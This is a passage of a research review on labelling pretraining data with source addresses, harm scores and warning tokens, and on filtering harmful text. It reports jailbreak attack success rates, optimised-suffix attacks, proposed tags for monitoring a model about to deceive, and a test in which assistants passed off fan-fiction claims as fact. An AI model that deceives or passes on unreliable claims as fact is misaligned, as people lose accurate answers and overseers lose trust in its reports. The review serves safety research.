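A search works less well when the researcher does not know the wording in advance. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for terms from a dictionary of slurs and other weaponised words, and found at least one in more than 1.2 billion English documents. The most frequent English matches were words related to sex, and common matches in other languages included the words for "dying" and "killing". Such words also appear in medical advice, history and news. Rare terms were more informative, such as some names of chemical weapons, which have few other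 uses and appeared in several languages besides English. Even so, a match does not show whether the page gives instructions or reports on a disarmament treaty.

### The cost of labelling a trillion tokens

Documents in Essential-Web average about 1,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens are about a billion pages. Labeling every page would take very little storage. One byte can distinguish 256 labels, and with an eight-byte identifier for each page, the whole file would take up 9 gigabytes. By comparison, the English part of the Apertus data indexed by Altemir Mariñas and colleagues takes up about 2,600 gigabytes per trillion tokens. Even full propella-1 descriptions, at roughly 600 bytes per page, would need only 600 gigabytes before compression.

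Putting the labels into the model's input takes more compute, because the model has to process them even if developers use loss masking. A ten-token label on every page would add 10 billion tokens, or 1 percent. One-token labels on individual sentences, which could separate the curator's words from the party's, would add about 4 percent if a page had 40 sentences. Pasting in the whole propella-1 description would add about 14 percent.

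The largest expense is producing the labels. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a topic of a few words for each document, based on its first 1,024 tokens. This took roughly 1,500 GPU hours, about as many as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, and they considered it too expensive for practical use. Labeling a trillion tokens this way would take about 9,400 GPU hours. The table compares this with estimates based on speeds that other researchers measured, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. The GPUs differed in type, so the comparison is approximate.

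| Labelling model | Output for each page | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters (Hojel and colleagues) | Labels in 12 categories | 3,800 | $7,600 |
| 8 billion parameters (Gao and colleagues) | A topic of a few words | 9,400 | $19,000 |
| 4 billion parameters (Idahl and colleagues) | 18 properties | 10,300 | $21,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, short answers (Hojel and colleagues) | About 50 tokens | 44,000 | $88,000 |
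| 32 billion parameters, long answers (Hojel and colleagues) | About 800 tokens | 198,000 | $400,000 |

Whether labeling adds much to the compute needed for training depends on the size of the model that developers train with the labels. At the speed Gao and colleagues reported, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 49,000 GPU hours. Labels from the 4-billion-parameter model would add about a fifth to that, while long answers from the 32-billion-parameter model would take four times as many GPU hours as the training itself. Training a model ten times as large would take about ten times as many GPU hours, so the same two sets of labels would add about 2 percent and 40 percent. Developers can also reuse labels for later models, as Hojel and colleagues expect other researchers to do with theirs.

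A developer could save money by using a small model first and sending only the difficult pages to a large one. If the figures from Mendu and colleagues are typical, pages that promote, discuss or report harm make up at most about 15 percent of a web corpus. Having the 32-billion-parameter model write long answers for only those pages would take about 30,000 GPU hours, or $60,000. The small model would have to send on every page that might be harmful, including those it was unsure about, because the large model could not correct mistakes on pages it never received. The small model would be especially likely to miss satire written in polite language.

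## Training with the source address in front of each document

Developers can put a source on every page without using a model to label it, because the crawler has already recorded the page's address. Since 2019, researchers have trained models with these addresses in front of the text, a method they call metadata conditioning. Several have also trained comparison models on the same text without addresses, so their results show what a model gains from the addresses.

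### Control codes

The idea goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which describes a 1.63-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce. Every sequence of the model's training text began with a "control code" for the kind of source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. For a large set of web pages, the page's full address followed the code. Anyone using the model also has to start with a code.

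The code can change the meaning of the words that follow it. When the researchers entered "A knife" under the code Reviews, the model continued "is a tool and this one does the job well" and gave the knife four stars. Under Horror, it continued the same prompt with a stabbing motion and a scream. For whole documents, a one-word label was enough to separate a sincere description from fiction.

Addresses worked in a similar way, even when the researchers made them up. They tried three invented CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, which differed only in the year. For 2014 the model wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. For September 2007 it wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, although Blair had left office that June. The address influenced the article's style and rough period but did not ensure that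 it was accurate.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse to estimate where a text might have come from:

p(code | text) is proportional to p(text | code) × p(code)

Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same starting probability p(code), because the real proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie.", the most likely sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the most likely sources were a forum for simple explanations and one for science. They warn that the model does not distinguish true statements from false ones, and that competing claims often have the same source because people argue there. Given the 1934 leaflet's sentences, the method could at best find sites where such words appear, and these might include the sites of both museums and sympathisers.

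### MeCo, step by step

The method that Gao and colleagues developed, called MeCo for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", is meant to improve a model even when it gets no address at use. It has four steps:

1. Shorten each document's address to the domain name, so that a Wikipedia article about Bill Gates gets "en.wikipedia.org".
2. Put "URL:" and the domain name on a line before the document, followed by a blank line.
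3. Apply loss masking to that line. In early trials, training on the address as well made the results slightly worse.
4. After 90 percent of the training, remove the addresses and train on plain documents for the last 10 percent. This is the cooldown. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, continues on its existing schedule.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, leaving the addresses off the last 16 billion. They then gave it ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples and no addresses in each prompt. It scored 56.7 on average, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of text without addresses. A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens, 50% more, to reach 56.7.

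The one-point gain was small and uneven. The score rose by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science but fell by 1.6 on a test about social situations. Gao and colleagues did only one training run for each setting, but the gain recurred in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with two other web corpora, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model did not get better at predicting plain text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model.

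The cooldown was essential. A model trained with addresses to the end averaged only 50.3 when tested without them, more than five points below the ordinary model. On a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 28.8 instead of 42.7. Mixing in 10 percent plain documents throughout training prevented most of the drop and gave an average of 56.4, slightly below the result with a cooldown.

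### Random strings in place of addresses

Readers trust an encyclopedia's address more than an anonymous forum's because they recognize the names. To test whether the model needed meaningful names, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7.

The readable meaning of the address therefore contributed nothing to the gain. A random string was enough, though it shows only which documents come from the same place. Short topics written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6. Using only the last part of the domain name, such as "org", worked less well, presumably because it groups millions of unrelated sites together.

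A random string can restore the connection between documents that shuffling destroys, much as the archival principle of respect des fonds preserves connections by keeping records from the same source together. Grouping documents this way does not require the model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may improve because it learns to give more weight to useful sources, or may only organise what it learns more neatly, without distinguishing sources by quality.

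The result with random strings does not rule out the first explanation, because a model can learn from experience what a meaningless string stands for. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people. They replaced each name with an alias and added definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions and the other only for definitions that did not.

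In a second round, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags but without questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from one source than from the other, although nothing in the tags themselves indicated which source was reliable.

The effect was small, and it appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. In a more direct test, the model had to give the name behind an alias. It did better when the definitions had a completely new tag than when they had the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. The model also learned some of the false definitions despite their tag. The experiment did not involve harmful behaviour, but it shows that a source label can affect how much a model learns from a text, at least for facts.

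### Supplying an address at use

Users can choose or make up a readable address, unlike a random string. Gao and colleagues put different addresses before the same questions, this time without worked examples. On a test of common sense, their model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned to associate these addresses with different kinds of text, and still did so after the cooldown.

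The researchers also made up a suitable address for each of their ten tests. These addresses helped the MeCo model more than the ordinary model because it had been trained with addresses. Its average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

To measure harm, Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short passages and scored them with Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is. When the MeCo model started from Wikipedia's address, the average toxicity of its passages was several times lower than that of the ordinary model without an address. The address also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less.

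This result is encouraging for anyone who controls the prompt, but it does not show that the model learned less from the toxic pages in its training data. Text written under Wikipedia's address should resemble Wikipedia, which contains little abuse. A user who wants abusive text could supply the address of an abusive site. Detoxify also scores only the passage, so a calm article recommending a boycott of the minority's shops might well score as less toxic than a museum page that quotes a slur.

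Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a way to make a label's influence stronger. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. They computed these scores with and without the label and exaggerated the difference:

score = plain score + γ × (labelled score − plain score)

The label has no effect when γ is 0 and its ordinary effect when γ is 1. The researchers mostly used 1.5. In the earlier example of the novel and manual, a harmful continuation had a probability of 0.128 without a label and 0.01 with the label "manual". If all other continuations count as one alternative, a γ of 1.5 lowers the probability further, to about 0.003. With the label "novel", the same setting raises it from 0.6 to about 0.83, so the safety of a stronger label depends on the person or program that chooses it.

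### Which labels speed up learning

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi mainly studied which kinds of metadata help a model learn. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Nine tenths of the documents began with metadata between two special markers, and the rest began with the same markers with nothing between them. They compared full addresses, scores for educational quality, and labels for topic and format.

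Only the addresses helped. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Adding a quality score to the address removed the benefit and lowered the average to 46.1. The researchers also tried the MeCo recipe, but it scored no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, model and testing software may explain this, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure in this field.

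In *Beyond URLs*, a later study, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) traced the difference between labels to how finely they divide the documents. The earlier quality scores had only three levels, so they replaced them with scores in tenths of a point. They also replaced the 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions written by a language model. The table shows the average score on the nine tests when the models were given five worked examples and no label.

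| Label before each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, in tenths | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Models trained with full addresses or fine quality scores matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens, and the model trained with free descriptions did so after 80 billion. Combining addresses with fine quality scores sped up early learning but had no lasting benefit.

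The last row is a reason to interpret the others cautiously. Blank tokens contain no information about a document, yet they recovered part of the gain. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of that quality.

These findings suggest that a framing label with six values, such as assertion, quotation, fiction, warning, satire and evidence, would be coarse and might not raise test scores at all. A developer who judged it only by those scores would probably drop it. Labels can also have uses besides speeding up training. In the earlier study, the coarse topic and format labels did not raise test scores, but they worked well for steering what the model wrote.

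The last part of a full address often summarises the page, and the model can copy words from it when predicting the text. Domain names largely avoid this problem. If the museum's page had an address ending in "boycott-leaflet-1934", the words "boycott" and "leaflet" would become easier to predict. An admirer's page could have the same ending, so the model would learn nothing from the ending about how either page presents the leaflet.

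Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also tried putting labels after the document and training the model to predict them. This helped less than putting them in front, but free-form descriptions of topic and format still raised the average to 47.3. Putting framing labels at the end has an advantage that nobody has tested. To predict "quotes propaganda as evidence" after reading the museum's page, the model would have to take the curator's closing condemnation into account.

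At least one large model has already been trained with labels of this sort. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time, whose developers put a line of metadata before every pretraining example. The line gave the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and the source. The developers first trained the model to predict this line along with the text, and later masked it. This shows that labels are practical in large-scale training, but the label "book" doesn't distinguish a novel about a poisoner from a pesticide manual.

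### Short prompts

In the first study by Fan and colleagues, addresses helped only when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars may explain this difference between prompts, especially their results for models given only part of the metadata.

Each of the 32 grammars resulted from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the metadata could reveal one, three or all five of the choices. The table shows the percentage of sentences the models completed grammatically when tested without metadata.

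| Choices revealed in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 |
| Five | 0 | 74 | 83 |

A little metadata barely hurt performance with short prompts and helped somewhat with long ones. More metadata made the model dependent on being told the source. To check this explanation, the researchers tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity using simple classifiers. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices revealed. After 50 or 100 symbols, the gap between these models and the others had largely closed.

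All the models had about the same average prediction error when they got no metadata, so the damage did not show in that average. Higuchi and colleagues think that better prediction from a known source made up for worse guesses about the source. Anyone who relies on the average to check for damage from labels could therefore miss it.

Mixing plain sentences into the training did not prevent the failure. The researchers did not try a cooldown at the end, which might have helped. Their grammars also shared the same symbols, whereas a few words of English often reveal a lot about their source.

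The finding still matters for safety because people often write short prompts. Suppose a user types one line of the leaflet without explanation. A model that has always had a label to distinguish the party's pages from the museum's may be worse at recognising the line as propaganda than a model that had to learn the difference from the words alone.

### Labels that a model can cite

The position of a label also determines whether the model can later name its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer questions and cite the training document that contained the answer. They wrote 100,000 documents of facts about invented people, gave each document an identifier, and continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then fine-tuned the model to cite half of the documents and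 tested it on the other half.

With an identifier at the start of each document, the model gave worse answers and could cite almost nothing from the test half. The identifier comes before the facts, so the model is never trained to go from a fact to its source. Putting the identifier once at the end did not help much either, because the model then associated it with the whole document rather than with any single fact.

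Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of citation was right 47 percent of the time. But this method added about 80 percent more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that took less compute was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Both methods required Khalifa and colleagues to include each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time.

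Loss masking would defeat this purpose, because a model that is not trained to predict identifiers does not learn to produce them. MeCo's addresses therefore help a model use a source but not name it. On the museum's page, a label after each sentence could also attribute the party's sentences to the party and the curator's to the museum. The experiment used only short, invented statements of fact, so it is unknown whether this would work for real web pages.

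### Whether provenance in training changes answers

Most of these experiments measured general test scores, which can rise for many reasons. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used a more direct test, based on facts that differ between countries. For example, the answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" depends on the country.

Both models in each pair trained from scratch on the same 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. For one model, every article began with its source address, country and continent, while the other trained on the articles alone. The architecture and training settings were identical, so any difference within a pair should come from the metadata or from chance variation between training runs.

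The test had 1,700 questions, each asked once for each of two countries with different answers. The researchers counted a switch when the order of the model's scores moved towards the right answer for both countries. They named the country in the prompt for both models, so only the training differed.

The model with 3 billion parameters switched its answer on 21.4 percent of the questions when trained without metadata and on 24.1 percent when trained with it. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0 and 7.8 percent. This is the cleanest evidence so far that provenance seen in training changes a model's answers. The effect is modest. At the larger size, training with metadata added about 47 questions out of 1,700, and both versions of the model still failed on most of the questions. Naming the country in the prompt and using a larger model each made much more difference than adding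 metadata.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the difference could still be due to chance, although it went the same way at both sizes. They also found that the address alone brought most of the benefit in predicting local news, and adding the country and continent changed little. When they left out all the articles from one continent, the model predicted news from there less well, whatever metadata they supplied.

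### How ordinary models weigh sources

Trained assistants do not always act on a document's source address when they are given one. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave commercial and open models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, each labeled with a source address and written in that source's style. The sources ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan and the story site fanfiction.net. The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows the failure rates, in percent, of three of the models when one of the documents was fan fiction.

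| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the story has the answer | 99.8 | 99.8 | 71.3 |
| Choose *Britannica* when the two disagree | 24.3 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Keep the story's claims out of a factual summary | 29.5 | 48.7 | 6.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the story when it had both, so it could clearly tell them apart. When the story was the only source, o3 repeated its invented figures as fact nearly every time. For one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used with caution, but then included a grant programme that existed only in the story. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

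Ahdritz and Kleiman think that part of the problem is pretraining on documents without metadata, which leaves models to tell sources apart mainly by style. They suggest that capable models trained with addresses might do better, but they did not test any. Their results also point to a second weakness, which better labels in pretraining might not fix. The models could see the address and judge it correctly when asked, but they did not habitually act on that judgment.

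### Harmful text and the finished assistant

None of these researchers measured whether a finished assistant is less likely to imitate harmful text if that text was labeled in training. Gao and colleagues did not study how addresses interact with post-training, and their toxicity test used a base model with an address in the prompt. Fan and colleagues leave open whether metadata can improve post-training. Mukherjee and colleagues made chat versions of their models but were interested in facts about places.

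A developer could adapt MAPLE's design to the question by training two models on the same corpus, including the leaflet and many texts like it, with labels added to only one copy. Both models would then get the same post-training. A tester would ask each assistant where to shop in the town, without supplying a label, and count how often it recommended avoiding the minority's shops.

It is hard to predict which model would do better. Labels might help the model connect the call for a boycott with the party's pages, so that less of it appeared in the assistant's own replies. But in several of these experiments, models trained with addresses learned more from the same amount of text. Nothing limits this effect to harmless text, so the labelled model might also learn the leaflet's argument more thoroughly.

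## Marking harmful text during pretraining

If a document is marked only with its source address, the model has to learn which sources contain harmful text. Developers can also label the text itself. In conditional training, they add a label to each piece of training text marking it as good or bad, then supply the good label whenever someone uses the model. The aim is a model that has learned from insults and threats but does not write them.

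### Five ways to train on unwanted text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this method with four others and with ordinary pretraining. They wanted to reduce offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They used software to score every sentence or line of code in the training data. For offensive language they used Detoxify, the classifier Gao and colleagues later used to test MeCo. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

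| Method | Treatment of text with a bad score |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Leave out documents with a bad average score and repeat the rest to fill the gap |
| Conditional training | Keep every sentence, with a "good" or "bad" token in front of it |
| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of the bad sentence's tokens instead of raising it |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiply each sentence's effect on training by exp(score / β), where β is a setting, so that bad sentences count for less |
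| Advantage-weighted regression | Do the same, but with each score measured against the score expected at that point |

Conditional training worked best overall. Passages the ordinary model wrote without a prompt had an average toxicity of 0.0141 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1. Passages the conditionally trained model wrote when started with the good token averaged 0.0011, and that score was still falling when training ended. The conditionally trained model matched the ordinary one on most tests of general ability but did worse at solving programming problems.

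Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text in all three tasks, but it lowered general ability more than any other method in the personal information and code tasks. The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly.

Korbak and colleagues then had another model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained model's replies were still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. But almost every model got worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

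The researchers also tried adding the labels later in training. A model that got them only in the second half produced 0.0018 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0013 for a model that had them throughout. They concluded that learning the wanted behaviour from the start is better than learning the unwanted behaviour and then trying to unlearn it.

The good and bad tokens contain little information about framing. For the toxicity task, the researchers counted only about the safest 5 percent of sentences as good, so the bad token preceded a lot of harmless prose. Detoxify also scored each sentence separately, so it would have scored "Do not buy from them" on the museum's page without the curator's introduction. Because that sentence contains no insult or swear word, it might have received a better score than a sentence in which the curator quoted a slur.

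### Labels for fiction, deceit and crime

Others soon proposed more descriptive labels. Rallio (2023) compared them with film ratings and the tags on fan fiction sites in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-data organisation LAION. The project put tags and a short synopsis before each training example and released models with up to 20 billion parameters. Rallio argued that auditors and users could read such tags, whereas companies usually keep their instructions and reward models private. Google used a similar method for PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues report that labelling only a fraction of the data was enough for good results on toxicity.

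Later in 2023, the engineer Roger Dearnaley proposed on a web forum that developers extend conditional training to traits that matter for AI safety. Classifiers would add tags at the start and end of training passages that show deceit, criminality or a desire for power. During generation, software would set the probability of the opening deceit tag to zero, so that the model could never begin a passage it would have tagged as deceitful. Developers could also monitor the tag's probability before it was set to zero, since a rise would show that the model was about to deceive someone. Dearnaley suggested further tags for whole documents, such as fiction, research and opinion.

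One reader objected that a model unable to produce bad text could not warn anyone about it, and pointed to the distinction between use and mention. Dearnaley agreed that the tags had to follow this distinction. If Alice honestly reports that Bob is lying, her sentence should not get a deceit tag. The proposal therefore depends on classifiers that recognise framing. Dearnaley thought GPT-4 could already do this, but Gligorić and colleagues found that it mistook about a fifth of mentions for uses. Another reader worried that a bug or leaked model weights would let somebody switch the bad behaviour on. Dearnaley suggested training a second model to copy the first with the dangerous tags permanently off. He tested none of this, and noted that a full test would require training a model from scratch.

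Tice and colleagues do not recommend removing discussions of misaligned AI, because a model trained without them would understand the subject poorly and be less useful to safety researchers and policymakers. They suggest that developers could, in theory, keep all of this text and train the assistant to take on an unrelated persona with its own special token, which would identify a character instead of rating a document. They think their first attempt, which used stories about a virtuous character, worked less well because the stories had perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the character should behave as their main documents did.

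### SafeLM's scores and rewritten pages

The fullest test of harm labels so far is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained it on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, and combined a warning token with several changes to the data.

The researchers first scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a sample, then used those scores to develop cheaper scorers for the whole corpus. They ran two of these, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier, and kept the higher score for each page. Keeping the higher score catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

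Under the scoring instructions, the model should consider context and tone, but the levels depend on what a text contains, with no exceptions for quotation, history or fiction. Mild swearing gets a 1, a brief mention of a crime gets a 3, and calls to action against a group get a 5. A text's score is the highest level that applies to any part of it.

Some of the models the researchers tried and rejected as scorers made obvious mistakes. One gave a score of 4 to a playful article about motorised sunglasses, listing self-harm and radiation as the reasons. The article opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Another model flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergarten as illegal activity.

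Maini and colleagues propose that every new dataset come with a "data safety report card" showing how many pages have each score and how often certain harmful phrases, grouped into 14 categories, occur per million tokens. Like a data card, it describes the dataset as a whole. A phrase from a threat counts the same in a court judgment as in the threatening letter. The researchers note that even their rewritten data should not have a count of zero, because it still explains sensitive topics.

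Recontextualization means rewriting a harmful text so that the new version explains or condemns what the old one contained. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, did this for pages with scores from 1 to 3, turning them into formats such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and child. Its instructions were to keep all the ideas, explain why each sensitive one is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read alone. The rewritten pages total more than 100 billion tokens.

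In one example, the original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Its caption describes the three Black victims and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism.

The original page was already closer to a museum's page than to propaganda, since its caption explains what the postcard is. By the researchers' standards it still needed a clearer frame, which the rewriting supplied. But the excerpt of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print doesn't mention Duluth, 1920, or the page's most revealing fact, the trade in souvenirs.

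The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They replaced the words "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations. They also used these dialogues to make articles on ethics in the style of educational websites, and they call these articles "moral education data".

### A warning token and a search that avoids it

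Software inserts the warning token at random positions in unsafe text that the researchers have not rewritten, and never in safe text. The insertions amount to 5 percent of the passage's length. Rates of 3 and 10 percent worked less well.

As in conditional training, the model learns to predict the token. For an ideal predictor, the probability would be roughly:

p(warning token next | text) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text)

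The model gives the token a probability of about 4.5 percent when the text so far makes a passage 90 percent likely to be unsafe, and close to zero when the text is almost certainly safe. Software can read this probability as a running estimate of harm without showing the token to a user.

The researchers' decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this estimate to choose what the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished replies, extends each of them by one token in several ways, and retains the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a check before the last step:

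1. Extend each unfinished reply with its most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended version, look up the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the most probable replies and repeat.

The method compares the candidates with one another rather than with a fixed standard of safety. It always keeps the less harmful half and discards the rest, even if all the candidates are harmless or all are harmful.

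### How much the token adds

Maini and colleagues measured safety by the attack success rate, which is how often a model complied with harmful requests from four standard collections. All their models had rates near zero after being trained as assistants with safety examples included. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and the differences between the models reappeared. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning.

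| Pretraining data | Attack success rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education data as well | 20.0 |
| All of these, with the warning token and Safe Beam Search | 8.4 |

Changes to the data account for most of the fall from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The token and the search together account for the last 11.6 points. The table does not separate their effects or include a model that used the token with otherwise unaltered web text, so it cannot show what the token would do alone. The changes to the data barely changed the models' average on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which stayed between 42.7 and 43.5 percent.

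When the researchers introduced the token only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30 percent, almost four times the rate when they used the token in pretraining. They explain that fine-tuning hides unsafe behaviour without removing it, so a little more training on another subject exposes it again.

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of tagging early. The figure of about 8 percent comes from the model trained with the full recipe, including the rewritten pages and refusals, while the other model had ordinary pretraining. Late tagging lowered the rate from its own baseline of 38.8 percent to about 30 percent, or by roughly 9 points, and early tagging lowered it by 11.6 points. Korbak and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for starting early, because both of its conditions used the same training text.

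Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, studied the timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text at the start, after 20 percent of training or after 60 percent. Until then, they used only safe pages. One model trained only on safe pages throughout.

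With Safe Beam Search, introducing the safety data at the start of pretraining gave the lowest attack success rates on ordinary harmful requests. With standard decoding, which ignores the token, waiting until 20 or 60 percent of the way through was often better. Waiting also made Safe Beam Search more resistant to attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request. Models that started later saw less of the safety data, so timing and quantity changed together, but more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

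Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise unsafe pages from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked best on models that had seen the token from the beginning, which suggests the token makes a model represent harmful text more distinctly. Because the classifiers learned from the same kind of safety scores, the result does not show whether the models also distinguished quoted harmful text from sincere harmful text.

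### The same token for the museum and the party

Under SafeLM's scoring rules, the 1934 leaflet would probably get a 5, because it calls for action against a minority. The museum's page could well get a 5 too, because it contains the same call and a page gets the highest score that applies to any part of it. Both pages would then contain the same warning token.

On the museum's page, about 27 of these tokens would be spread over about 530 tokens of text. Roughly seven would fall in the curator's own sentences, which make up a quarter of the page. The model would learn to predict the token when someone condemns persecution as well as when someone incites it. With Safe Beam Search, it might then avoid the whole subject and fail to give an honest answer to a pupil who asks what happened to the shopkeepers.

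Pages like the museum's are fairly common. Mendu and colleagues found that 3.5 percent of pages in the web corpus FineWeb discuss or report hate and violence, while only 0.3 percent promote them. A token that marked both kinds would therefore appear on more than ten pages that only discuss the harm for every page that promotes it. For sexual content in unfiltered web pages, harmful pages outnumber informative ones, 2.2 percent to 0.5 percent, so a token based on content alone would be much more accurate there.

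A developer could instead use two tokens, one for text that promotes harm and one for text that reports it, and have the search avoid only the token for promotion. Inserting the tokens inside the quotation could also help the model connect the framing with the quoted words. Because the leaflet's words are the same on both pages, the model would have to use the curator's introduction to predict which token comes next, at least until the first token appeared. The curator's closing condemnation would still not help, because it comes after the quotation.

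Maini and colleagues did not try this, and Mendu and colleagues have not yet trained a language model on data sorted by their labels. The labels would also contain many errors, because HarmFormer often misclassifies reports of hate as promotion of it.

Rewriting avoids the need for a label. Each sentence in the new version is supposed to be safe alone, so the frame survives even if software cuts the document in the middle. Using the model doesn't require a token either, so nobody can misuse one to trigger the behaviour it marks. But rewriting replaces the source. A model trained on a parent's gentle account of a boycott would learn that boycott leaflets existed and were wrong, but not how they sounded. It might then be worse at recognising a new leaflet, particularly one as polite and practical as the original, and a historian could not use it to find out what the party office wrote.

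The new text also misrepresents its origin, since Llama wrote the conversation and the parent and child never existed. Developers could limit the damage by storing the original text and its address with the rewritten version, so that people could check what had changed.

### Leaving the text out

The simplest alternative is to remove harmful pages before training. This doesn't require a token, special decoding or trust in the model's judgment, and a model cannot repeat a document it wasn't trained on. There is strong evidence that removal works when the aim is to keep a model from learning about a particular subject.

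Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents. To predict medical text as well as the models trained without medical documents, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of their computing power. It needed less than a seven-thousandth to match the models trained without medical tokens. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and the filtered models kept nearly all their ability in other subjects.

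*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar result for text related to biological threats. Models trained without it lacked the knowledge, and the safeguard withstood tampering. The paper contrasts this with the failure of filtering to prevent toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It suggests that filtering works for a pathogen recipe because the recipe consists of exact facts that a model can't easily guess, while insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge. It also suggests that a model may need to understand such behaviour to resist it.

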